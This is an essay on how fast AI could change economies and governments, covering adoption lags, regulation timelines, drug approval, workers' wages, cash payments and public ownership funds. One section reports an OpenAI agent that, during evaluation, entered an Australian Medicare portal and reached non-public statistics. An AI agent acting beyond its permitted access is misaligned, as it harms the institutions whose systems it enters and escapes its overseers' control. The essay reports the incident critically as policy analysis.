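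Large companies are adopting AI faster, but many have yet to see a financial return. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This fits the history of electrification, in which owners bought motors long before they benefited much from them. It would also fit if many firms had overestimated AI, and the survey isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

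Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it. Better models could take over some of the checking, but they can't increase users' need for apps.

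Narayanan and Kapoor have similar evidence on individuals. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis went from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. But barriers to adoption can also fall quickly. Use of the reasoning models rose dramatically when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 with a feature that chose the model for users, so they didn't need decades to adapt.

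None of this refutes MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose decade of rapid change begins after AI matches human researchers. The most relevant early sign for their view would be faster progress inside AI companies, where a model can be useful even if nobody outside downloads it. METR found such a sign at Anthropic, which was improving its models about twice as fast as before on some tasks, but this is still far from a tenfold acceleration across technology.

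### How long a law takes

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and the act entered into force in August 2024. Some of its rules took effect in 2025. The main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. Amendments in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first high-risk duties will begin more than six and a half years after the proposal, if the EU doesn't postpone them again.

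Illinois has a shorter gap. Its governor signed SB 315, an AI law, in July 2026, and the audits it requires start in 2028.

Such a gap can be understood by comparing it with growth in the length of tasks that AI can do, which METR measures by how long the tasks take a skilled human. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a doubling time of about seven months, while *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives roughly four months. The table applies both doubling times.

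| Gap | Months | Doublings at four months each | Doublings at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, proposal to first high-risk duties | 79 | 19.8 (about 900,000-fold) | 11.3 (about 2,500-fold) |
| EU postponement alone, August 2026 to December 2027 | 16 | 4 (16-fold) | 2.3 (about 5-fold) |
| Illinois SB 315, signing to January 2028 | 17 | 4.3 (about 19-fold) | 2.4 (about 5-fold) |

The first row is too uncertain to take literally. It implies that a system that could do one-hour tasks at the start would end up doing tasks of about 900,000 hours, or 450 years of full-time work. No test contains such a task, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The four-month rate also comes from recent models, so applying it back to 2021 exaggerates past progress. Small changes in the rate have a very large effect over six years, as the gap between 900,000 and 2,500 hours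 shows.

METR's usual measure counts a task length as within reach if an AI system succeeds half the time, which wouldn't be reliable enough for running a pharmacy. Its tasks also have clear goals, unlike much of the work in a ministry or a hospital. So even if task lengths kept doubling, that wouldn't show how fast AI was changing people's lives.

The exact rate matters less over the shorter gaps. If a system can do a one-day task when the EU's postponement begins, it could do a one-week task by the time the postponement ends at the slower rate, or a three-week task at the faster one. Either change would matter to a regulator who had written rules for a tool that needs a person to check its work every day.

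Institutions are also better prepared than the dates of new laws suggest. A doctor who relies on a bad AI diagnosis can already face a malpractice suit, and medical device regulators can act without a new AI law. Narayanan and Kapoor think these rules are a large part of why doctors haven't handed their decisions over to chatbots. The rules work best when AI enters a profession that already has them and the harm has an identifiable victim. They help less with a new kind of weapon, or with a model that a company uses only internally.

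The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask what evidence would change their minds, and whether it would arrive in time for them to change course. A government that tracks AI adoption could have years of warning about a change that spreads from firm to firm, but it would have almost none about an intelligence explosion inside a few companies, because the share of firms using AI could still be 22% when the explosion began.

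## Can governments deliver the benefits and limit the harms?

Some delays would remain even if officials had years of warning. In Arena Magazine, Ball blames a lack of political will for the failure to fix defense procurement and health care.

Governments often lack the will to reform because the harms of a reform are easier to see than its benefits. An official who approves a drug that kills patients may have to explain herself to Congress. If she delays a good drug by a year, the people who die waiting rarely learn that it could have saved them. She may already know this, and an AI adviser that explained it to her wouldn't change her incentives.

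Ball also fears that governments will add new obstacles. State legislators proposed nearly 650 AI-related laws in 2024, and he expected them to propose nearly 1,000 in 2025. He argues that such laws could hold back honest users while criminals ignore them. The counts overstate the problem, since most bills never become law. Criminals use the same commercial models as everyone else, so a law that made developers block dangerous requests would hinder criminals too.

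### One drug, from design to pharmacy

Suppose an AI system designs a pill for a chronic lung disease. The durations below are round figures for an ordinary new drug, and actual durations vary widely.

| Step | Rough duration | What more intelligence could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and design | 3 years | Choosing a target in the body and designing a molecule to hit it | Making the molecule and trying it on cells |
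| Laboratory and animal tests | 2 years | Predicting which molecules are toxic | Waiting for slow damage to show up in animals |
| Human trials | 6 years | Choosing doses and finding suitable patients | Waiting to see what happens to the patients |
| Approval | 1 year | Checking the data | Deciding how much risk to accept |
| Payment | 1 year | Estimating what the drug is worth | Deciding who pays for it |

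The steps add up to 13 years. If AI cut the design time by 90% and halved the time for laboratory and animal tests, patients would get the pill after a little over nine years. If AI made both steps instantaneous, it would still take eight years.

AI could do more good by designing better drugs than by designing drugs faster. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many medicines, even if each trial took as long as before.

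A better drug also needs a smaller trial, as Amodei pointed out. For a simple comparison of two groups, statisticians use a rule of thumb:

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients in each group, and $d$ is the drug's average effect divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary regardless of the drug. A trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the drug improves breathing by 0.2 standard deviations, researchers need 400 patients in each group. If it improves breathing by 0.8, they need only 25. Clinics that enroll 400 patients a year would take two years to fill the larger trial and less than seven weeks to fill the smaller one. In both trials, researchers would still have to wait a year to see how patients are doing after a year.

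The smaller trial would also reveal much less about safety. Researchers have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. They would almost certainly miss it in a trial of 25. Regulators could approve the pill anyway and watch for harm afterwards, or insist on a larger trial. An AI system might learn to predict the side effect, but an official would have to decide when to trust the prediction and would take the blame if it was wrong.

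Approval doesn't get the pill to patients either. An AI system could estimate how many hospital stays the pill would prevent, but a health minister with a fixed budget would still have to choose between paying for the pill and paying for something else.

Weapons go through a similar sequence. AI might design a better drone in a week and refine it in thousands of simulated battles. The armed forces would still have to agree that they need it, and Pentagon staff start preparing each year's budget roughly two years before anyone can spend the money. Members of Congress may prefer an older aircraft built in their district. Engineers then have to test the drone, and a supplier has to set up a production line. Governments at war have often skipped or shortened many of these steps, which suggests that much of the delay is a choice.

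### Could AI help to reform the process?

Amodei thinks AI could help with the reforms, for example by helping create new jurisdictions where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy. Ball calls it "an entirely separate question" whether such ideas would matter in politics.

Amodei's reply works best where officials disagree about facts. If regulators reject smaller trials because they don't know how many side effects those trials would miss, better predictions could change their minds. The reply is weaker where people agree on the facts but want different things. A company that profits from slow approval of its rivals' drugs won't give up that advantage, even if an AI system measures it precisely.

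New jurisdictions are a more promising idea because they don't require everyone to agree. One small country could allow faster trials, attract researchers and show whether patients came to harm. But its parliament would first have to pass the law, and larger countries would have to accept the results before most patients could benefit.

### Reverse alignment

*What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, a 2026 essay in Noema magazine by Weyl, Evans and White, argues that even a perfectly aligned AI system could do serious harm in a society unprepared for it. Weyl and White lead research groups at Microsoft, and Evans is a sociologist who also does research at Google. They call for "reverse alignment," which means redesigning institutions, laws, norms and skills so that societies can use AI safely and share its benefits widely.

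Several of the many proposed measures would affect someone applying for a disability benefit. AI makes it easy to invent applicants and forge their documents, so the applicant would carry a digital credential that proves she is a real and unique person without revealing who she is. If officials used AI to judge her claim, they would have to keep a permanent record that legislators and the public could inspect. If they turned her down, she could use a free, publicly available legal model to challenge the decision about as quickly and cheaply as they had made it. The courts would use AI, under human supervision, to screen the extra cases. Trained civil servants in each ministry would involve citizens in designing the service, as Taiwan's "participation officers" do.

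Other measures are meant to help governments understand and pay for new technology. Legislatures would rebuild their own teams of analysts, such as the Office of Technology Assessment, which the US Congress stopped funding in 1995. Governments would also promise to buy useful products that don't exist yet, as the US did with COVID vaccines. For a new drug, this would help with the payment step, because the company would know before the trials that it had a customer.

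India shows both the value and the danger of such projects. Its digital identity system, Aadhaar, covers more than 1.3 billion people, and together with a free payment system it helped hundreds of millions of people get access to financial services. But when Aadhaar failed to recognize people, some of the poorest lost food rations and pensions. The applicant with the digital credential would need another way to prove her identity if it fails.

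Weyl and colleagues agree with Ball that good ideas are rarely lacking. They think there is a shortage of patient funding and of arrangements that let different groups work together. This diagnosis is more hopeful than a lack of will, because a foundation or a ministry can start funding such arrangements without waiting for majority support. But three of the five historical successes they describe followed a shock. The Bretton Woods system came after a depression and two world wars, the forerunner of the internet after Sputnik, and Taiwan's digital democracy after protesters occupied parliament for three weeks. They also admit that most "smart city" projects, which brought together similar coalitions, struggled to deliver results.

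Governments can act much faster when they only have to stop something. In mid-2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, and within hours the company had disabled them for every customer. That took only a few officials and one company, while a working benefits system needs cooperation from thousands of people, many of whom are still busy running the existing system.

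Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs has been careful about its own use of AI. In 2025, according to iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs trials AI-enabled search*, it became the first Australian federal agency to publicly try out AI search, which it used to help veterans navigate complex policies. The search tool used only public information and had no access to internal systems, which limited both the damage it could do and the help it could give. The department's staff were also starting a small trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, more than a year after a six-month pilot across the federal government. Veterans waiting for a decision would gain most from AI that speeds up their claims, but the department's tool for picking out medical details from claim documents was still a proof of concept. One department can't represent governments in general, but this example shows that a government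 with access to a good model can still be far from delivering a better service.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps. A developer creates a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Governments can intervene in the first two steps by restricting what companies build or release. Avoidance applies to the dangerous use, defense to the initial harm, and remedy to the wider damage.

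They expect restrictions on developers to become less practical as AI gets cheaper. In 2020 the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If the price had kept falling at that rate, it would be under $5,000 by 2026, and no regulator could supervise everyone who can afford that. They accept that a government could still supervise the few companies with the most advanced models. This would allow time to prepare before the same abilities became cheap.

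One of their examples is a small terrorist group that uses AI to attack the computers that run essential services, such as a city's power grid. Governments could help avoid the attack by agreeing to track and prosecute such groups across borders, and by getting better at spotting intruders before they strike. Grid operators could defend against it by using AI to find and fix weaknesses first, and by warning each other about attempted break-ins. If the power still failed, backup generators could keep hospitals running, engineers who had practiced restarting the grid could do it sooner, and a compensation scheme could spread the cost. These remedies would also help after a storm.

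Bernardi and colleagues describe a three-step cycle for choosing among these measures and checking that they work. A society identifies and assesses the risks, then finds and compares possible responses, then carries out the best ones, measures the results and starts again. For the hospital, officials would collect reports of attacks on power companies, compare the cost of generators with the cost of protecting the grid, and buy whichever they chose. Then they would cut the power in a drill to see whether the wards stayed lit.

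Governments have made visible progress on the first step since the paper first appeared in 2024. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) summarizes a joint warning issued that June by the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries. The agencies warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use by attackers, so assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date in months. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, later said this time had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If he is even roughly right, an agency that installs security fixes once a month could leave a weakness open for weeks after attackers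 are able to use it.

Australian officials had also given their agencies specific advice. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory*, online by late May 2026, warned that advanced AI was creating a "vulnerability storm" by making known weaknesses and old systems more dangerous. About three weeks later, an AI agent got into an Australian government website.

### The Medicare portal

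The agent belonged to OpenAI, which was evaluating an unreleased model. The agent gained access to non-public statistics in a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI said it had not reached any personal health records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the privacy consequences minor. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives the dates of the access, the notice and the hearing.

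| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 | The agent accesses the statistics | 0 |
| August | OpenAI learns of it | 44–74 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the government | 84 |
| October 6 | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry | 110 |
| November 10 | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a review | 145 |

The government spent more than half of the 145 days unaware that anything had happened, because OpenAI first failed to notice and then chose to investigate before telling anyone. OpenAI eventually wrote to the government at a publicly listed email address. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, then took four days to investigate and report the matter to the Signals Directorate, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

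The threat of punishment did little to prevent the incident because nobody at OpenAI had meant it to happen. Criminal law deters people who intend a harm or know they are risking one. The review therefore recommended that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offense for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. This could make developers more careful about testing, but courts would have to decide which steps are reasonable for a technology that changes every few months.

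The defenses failed to keep the agent out, and the agency apparently didn't notice the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Services Australia had some warning, since auditors had called its arrangements for managing cyber incidents "partly effective" two years earlier, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

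The damage was so small that it hardly tested the remedies. If the agent had altered payment records, many patients and doctors could have received the wrong amounts in 84 days.

The three-step cycle moved faster once the government knew. It ordered a review in September and had 18 recommendations within about two months of the email. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors training in real time and would notify affected parties even before it fully understood an incident. The company had alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

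The government has barely begun the third step. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that the review recommends only that officials consider making companies report such breaches, and sets no rule or start date. Some headlines, however, said Australia would require these reports. Albanese did promise a new AI safety regulator. The government plans to bring its AI bill to parliament in 2027, the Saudi newspaper Okaz reports, so any duties in it will begin more than six months after the access, and probably much later.

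Even so, the incident changed Australian policy. Ministers had said in April, in the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. Seven months later they wanted a new regulator with the power to impose large penalties. The political will that Ball finds missing appeared after a breach that did little damage. This is encouraging for harms that start small and embarrass somebody, but less so for a first incident that is already a disaster. It is also less encouraging for delivering benefits, because a failure to get a cure to patients doesn't lead to a parliamentary hearing.

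### What is left after the accidents

Accidents also affect how much a country gains from AI. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026), of the American research organization RAND, argues that what counts is the benefit left after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other, because nobody can foresee every way failures can combine. AI agents are entering many such systems, and they can act faster than people can respond.

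Jackson therefore thinks that a country that gets advanced AI later but handles accidents better could eventually overtake the leader. He illustrates this with a hypothetical runner-up whose costs are 5% lower. Adding more numbers shows when the argument works. Suppose advanced AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year, and the runner-up starts two years late.

| Leader's yearly costs | Leader's net benefit per year | Runner-up's net benefit per year | When the runner-up's total overtakes the leader's |
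|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | After 362 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | After 42 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After about 6 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | It is ahead from the start |

A 5% advantage in preventing accidents lets the runner-up win only if accidents wipe out nearly all of the benefits. If they wipe out a tenth, the runner-up would need to be far better at preventing them, or the leader's head start would have to be very short. The table also assumes that the benefits stay constant, but a leader that used its AI to build better AI could pull further ahead. Jackson's argument doesn't depend on the runner-up winning, though, because in every row the country that handles accidents better gains more each year than it otherwise would.

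Many of his recommendations are cheap and familiar. A company can cap how many orders an AI agent may place in an hour, so a mistake produces ten unwanted deliveries instead of ten thousand. A power company can keep the equipment and skills to run its network by hand. Both precautions have drawbacks, since the cap will sometimes block a legitimate rush of orders and the manual controls will sit idle most of the time. In a Deloitte survey he cites, only one in five companies already using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

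Companies may invest too little in protection because they don't bear the full cost of their own failures. If one firm's agent disrupts a shared payment network, other firms lose money too. Those firms may see little point in protecting themselves if another firm's carelessness can still bring the network down. Jackson notes that businesses faced the same problem with security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that they could solve it by working together or with government leadership.

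Jackson warns that accidents abroad could also harm countries that never joined the race to build advanced AI, without any benefits to offset the harm. At the Australian inquiry, Kwon suggested that local organizations invest more in protecting their websites. This is sensible advice, but Australians would then be paying to protect themselves from mistakes made by companies like his.

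## How would ordinary people earn a living and share in the gains?

Most adults live on their own wages or a relative's, so a cure or an AI tutor helps them only if they can still pay the rent. Andreessen expects people who lose their jobs to find new ones, as workers eventually did after earlier inventions. Economists have tried to work out under what conditions that would happen.

### When machines raise wages, and when they lower them

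A new house needs drawings and bricklaying. If AI makes the drawings almost free, houses cost less, people order more of them, and builders compete for bricklayers, whose pay rises. But if a robot can then do a bricklayer's work for $8 an hour, no builder will pay a person much more than that, however rich the country has become. The bricklayers can still earn more in other jobs if people do that work more cheaply than machines and there is enough of it for everyone who needs a job.

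Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, turn this reasoning into a model. They divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computers improve, machines can do more of the tasks. The tasks complement each other, as drawings and bricklaying do, so a surplus of one is of little use without the others. In a simple version of the model, output is

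$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{a^2}{K} + \dfrac{(1-a)^2}{L}}$$

Here $a$ is the share of tasks that machines can do, $K$ is the number of machines, and $L$ is the number of workers. One machine does as much as one worker on any task it can do, and the wage is what one more worker adds to output. The formula holds until $a$ reaches $K/(K+L)$. Beyond that point, the tasks only humans can do aren't enough to employ everyone, so some people have to compete with machines on the other tasks. Output is then $K+L$, and the wage equals what one machine produces.

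| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker, 4 machines each | Wage, 4 machines each | Wage, 16 machines each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| 90% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With four machines per worker, automation first raises the wage and then pushes it back to where it started, even though output ends up five times as high. With sixteen machines per worker, workers are still doing very well when machines can do 80% of the tasks, because people are still needed for the rest. Investment in machines can therefore keep wages up, but only while some tasks still require people. Once machines can do every task, the wage would be 1 even with a million machines per worker.

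Korinek and Suh simulate several versions of this race between automation and investment. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never finish, wages rise forever, at about the pace rich countries saw over the past century. If machines can do every task within 20 years, or within five, the economy grows up to ten times as fast but wages collapse. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a lot of office work, but then progress stalls on harder tasks. Wages collapse at first and recover once investment catches up.

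Competition from machines need not push wages below what people need to live on. The economist Pascual Restrepo modeled an economy in which AI can do all the work that growth depends on. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), he found that total wages would end up at least as high as before AGI, while labor's share of national income would shrink toward zero. Suppose workers now earn 60 out of a national income of 100. If national income grew to 10,000 and they still earned 60, they would receive 0.6% of the total, but they could buy as much as before as long as the things they buy didn't become more expensive. Korinek and Suh show that scarce resources such as minerals can worsen the outlook for wages, and land might do the same if data centers and their owners bid up rents.

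Workers could keep sharing in the gains if even one essential task always needed people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that some essential physical work always will. In the simplest version of its model, labor keeps a fixed share of income, so if that share is 30%, workers get 30% however large the economy becomes. People could also choose to reserve some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs," give priests and judges as examples, and find that wages could keep growing if there were enough of them. Few people could work as priests or judges, but care work and live performance might employ many more.

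*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which surveys these models, calls their predictions for output "radically assumption-sensitive." The same is clearly true of wages. The models can't predict what a nurse will earn in 2040, but they do show that even if new jobs always appear, they will support workers only if machines can't do them more cheaply.

### Engels' pause

Britain has been through something like the scenario in which wages stall and then recover. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named the episode after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Allen compares output per worker with the real wage (the wage adjusted for prices).

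| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

If wages had kept up with output, the average worker in 1840 would have earned about 30% more. Real wages didn't grow at all from 1800 to 1830, the worst stretch, so someone who started work at 15 in 1800 was 45 before they began to rise. Meanwhile, profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late 18th century to over 40% by the mid-19th.

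Allen thinks the pause in wage growth and the recovery had the same cause. New machinery made capital more valuable, so profits rose. The owners saved much of their profit and built more factories, and by about 1860 they had built enough for wages to grow along with output. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimates that wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen does, which would mean workers benefited most. Allen finds Clark's data unconvincing. Others argue that bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and tariffs on grain kept food expensive, which would mean machinery contributed less to the pause.

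If Allen is right, rapid technical progress can leave a whole generation of workers with little to show for it, even when their grandchildren do well. With AI, that period might last years instead of decades, since investors can build data centers faster than Victorian mill owners could save the money for mills. But workers eventually benefited because the new factories needed them, so the parallel holds only if AI automates some work and not all of it. If AI and robots could staff the factories too, more investment would bring more machines without giving owners a reason to raise wages.

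### What has happened to young workers

AI has not caused mass unemployment. The best evidence of any harm concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen about 11% since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while employment in the other three-fifths had grown about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no such gap.

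Firms mostly did this by hiring fewer young people, and did not dismiss more of them. Their employment fell in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where people use it mainly to help with tasks. This pattern fits the theory well, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused it.

Remote work might be the real cause of the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. In all four countries, the share of hires going to juniors had fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level (Fortune, 2026). The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because the jobs AI can do are largely the jobs people can do from home. Taken alone, high exposure to either one predicted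 a fall of about five points in the junior share of hires. When Lambert and Schindler included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners they rarely meet, so they hire people who already know the job.

The Stanford team checked this by adding Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work to their analysis. The gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations fell only from 17.9 to 15.2 percentage points. It fell more, to 9.1 points, when they instead compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates. When they controlled for education, remote work and interest rates together, the gap was 8.0 points and no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI could be hurting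 graduates' job prospects, or the education control could be removing part of AI's real effect, since AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

The two studies also measure different things over different periods. Lambert and Schindler look at how hires divide between juniors and seniors, with data that stop in 2025, while the Stanford figures count everyone employed and run to mid-2026. The timing gives some support to each side. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, so something else must have started it. But the gap the Stanford team found was 15% in July 2025 and has kept widening, as one would expect if AI were doing more of the work each year.

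Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used official survey data to test whether AI has raised unemployment among recent graduates. Graduates usually look for their first jobs in the summer, so they compared June, July and August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate but didn't change the conclusion. They did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that allow remote work.

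This is more compatible with the Stanford result than it seems. A computer science graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now manages a shop counts as employed, so unemployment can stay flat while good first jobs disappear. Surveys of a narrow group can also miss a moderate effect. AI has probably kept some young people from getting a first job in exposed occupations, but how many is unclear. Remote work may well account for much of the fall in junior hiring.

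In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms. On average, the managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of beginners but also of experienced staff. In an experiment, the researchers asked some managers about routine extra work and others about work that needs judgment. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by about half a point on a five-point scale. This is reassuring for beginners who can already exercise judgment, but people usually learn it by doing routine work first. A firm that gives all of that work to AI may later run short of experienced people.

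### Cash payments

American unemployment insurance generally pays people who have lost a job, so it does little for people who were never hired. A regular payment to everyone would reach them. Andreessen fears that such payments would make people idle, and two programs offer some evidence on this.

Altman partly funded one of the largest American trials of cash payments, run by the research organization OpenResearch. It gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues reported in 2024 that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were two percentage points less likely to be in the labor force. Their other income fell by about $1,500 a year, so the $12,000 left them roughly $10,500 better off. They spent more on food, rent, transport and helping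 relatives. Their stress fell in the first year, but the improvement soon faded.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil money, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found no effect on overall employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people cut their hours while the extra spending created jobs for others.

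So modest payments don't seem to make many people stop working. Neither program shows what would happen if payments had to replace wages. The trial's recipients could take a job if the money ran out, and the rest of the economy carried on as usual. Alaska also shows that a dividend depends on continued political support. In 2016, when oil revenue fell, the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and legislators have argued over its size nearly every year since. People who had lost their wages, and with them much of their bargaining power, would have less to fall back on after a similar cut.

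### A share in the firms

A public fund could own part of the AI companies and pay everyone a dividend. If the companies made $1 trillion a year in profit and the fund owned a tenth of them, its share would be $100 billion, or about $385 a year for each of 260 million American adults. Paying each adult $12,000 a year, as the OpenResearch trial paid its participants, would cost about $3.1 trillion, a little under half of current annual US federal spending.

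| Yearly profit of the firms | Fund owns 10% | Fund owns half | Fund owns everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $385 each | $1,923 each | $3,846 each |
| $5 trillion | $1,923 each | $9,615 each | $19,231 each |
| $10 trillion | $3,846 each | $19,231 each | $38,462 each |

Even if the state owned all of the firms in the first row, the dividend would cover less than a third of the $12,000. If it owned a tenth, the firms would have to earn about $31 trillion to cover the full amount, roughly as much as the entire US economy now produces in a year. Actual dividends would be smaller, because the figures count all profit as paid out and a growing company would reinvest much of it. The fund would therefore pay little in the early years, when some people had already lost their jobs but AI had not yet made the country much richer. It would make more sense as a way to share a much larger economy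 later, if the public got its shares while they were still fairly cheap.

Altman proposed a larger version in 2021. Each year, big companies would pay 2.5% of their value in shares, landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land, and every adult would receive a portion. He thought that within ten years this might give 250 million adults about $13,500 each a year, or nearly $3.4 trillion in total. That would require companies and land to become far more valuable, as he expected.

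Governments have taken smaller steps that were not designed for AGI. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, but citizens receive nothing directly from the shares. Congress also voted that year to put $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. At 7% a year, that would grow to about $3,400 by the child's 18th birthday.

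A fund would also have to own the right assets. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that once AI can replace human thinking, physical capital such as chips and robots becomes the main limit on growth. AI's share of income might rise sharply and then fall. The public could end up owning a tenth of the companies that design the models while most of the money went to the owners of chips, power stations and land. A fund could avoid guessing which assets will earn the most by holding a bit of everything, as Norway's oil fund does with shares around the world.

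### Taxing profits or computing

Governments can also share in the profits by taxing them, without owning anything. They may have to, because income and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, much of it from wages. If wages shrank, the government would lose revenue just as more people needed help.

AI companies have themselves suggested some taxes. In 2025 Amodei suggested a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3% of the revenue an AI company earns each time someone uses its model. On revenue of $1 trillion, that would raise $115 per American adult. Later that year, Anthropic published a list of ideas from outside economists that included taxes on computing and a national fund with a stake in AI.

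A tax on computing would raise money and let people charge more for work that machines can also do. If a machine does an hour's work with $8 of computing, a 50% tax brings the cost to $12, so a person can charge up to $12 for the same work. But everyone who needs the work done also pays more, including a patient who wants a cheap diagnosis. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could bring workers significant gains, though the economy would give up a growing share of output.

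Letting machines do the work, taxing their owners' profits and distributing the proceeds would normally be better for people, since there would be more to share. But that depends on the government making the payments. Alaska, for example, has since 2016 paid residents smaller dividends from its oil fund than the formula in state law called for. Someone who doubts the government would pay could reasonably prefer a smaller economy in which employers still have to pay her a wage.

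### Countries with no AI companies to tax

Alaska and Norway could tax oil heavily because nobody can move an oil field. AI companies can move their profits much more easily, and most countries don't host a leading one. About 1.8 million people in the Philippines work in call centers and other services for foreign firms. If an American company replaced them with AI, much of the gain would go to the company, its customers and the US Treasury, while the Philippine government would lose taxpayers.

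Such a country could tax what its residents buy. If they spent $20 billion a year on foreign AI services, a 10% tax would raise $2 billion a year, or $40 each for 50 million adults. The tax might provoke retaliation. Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies in 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

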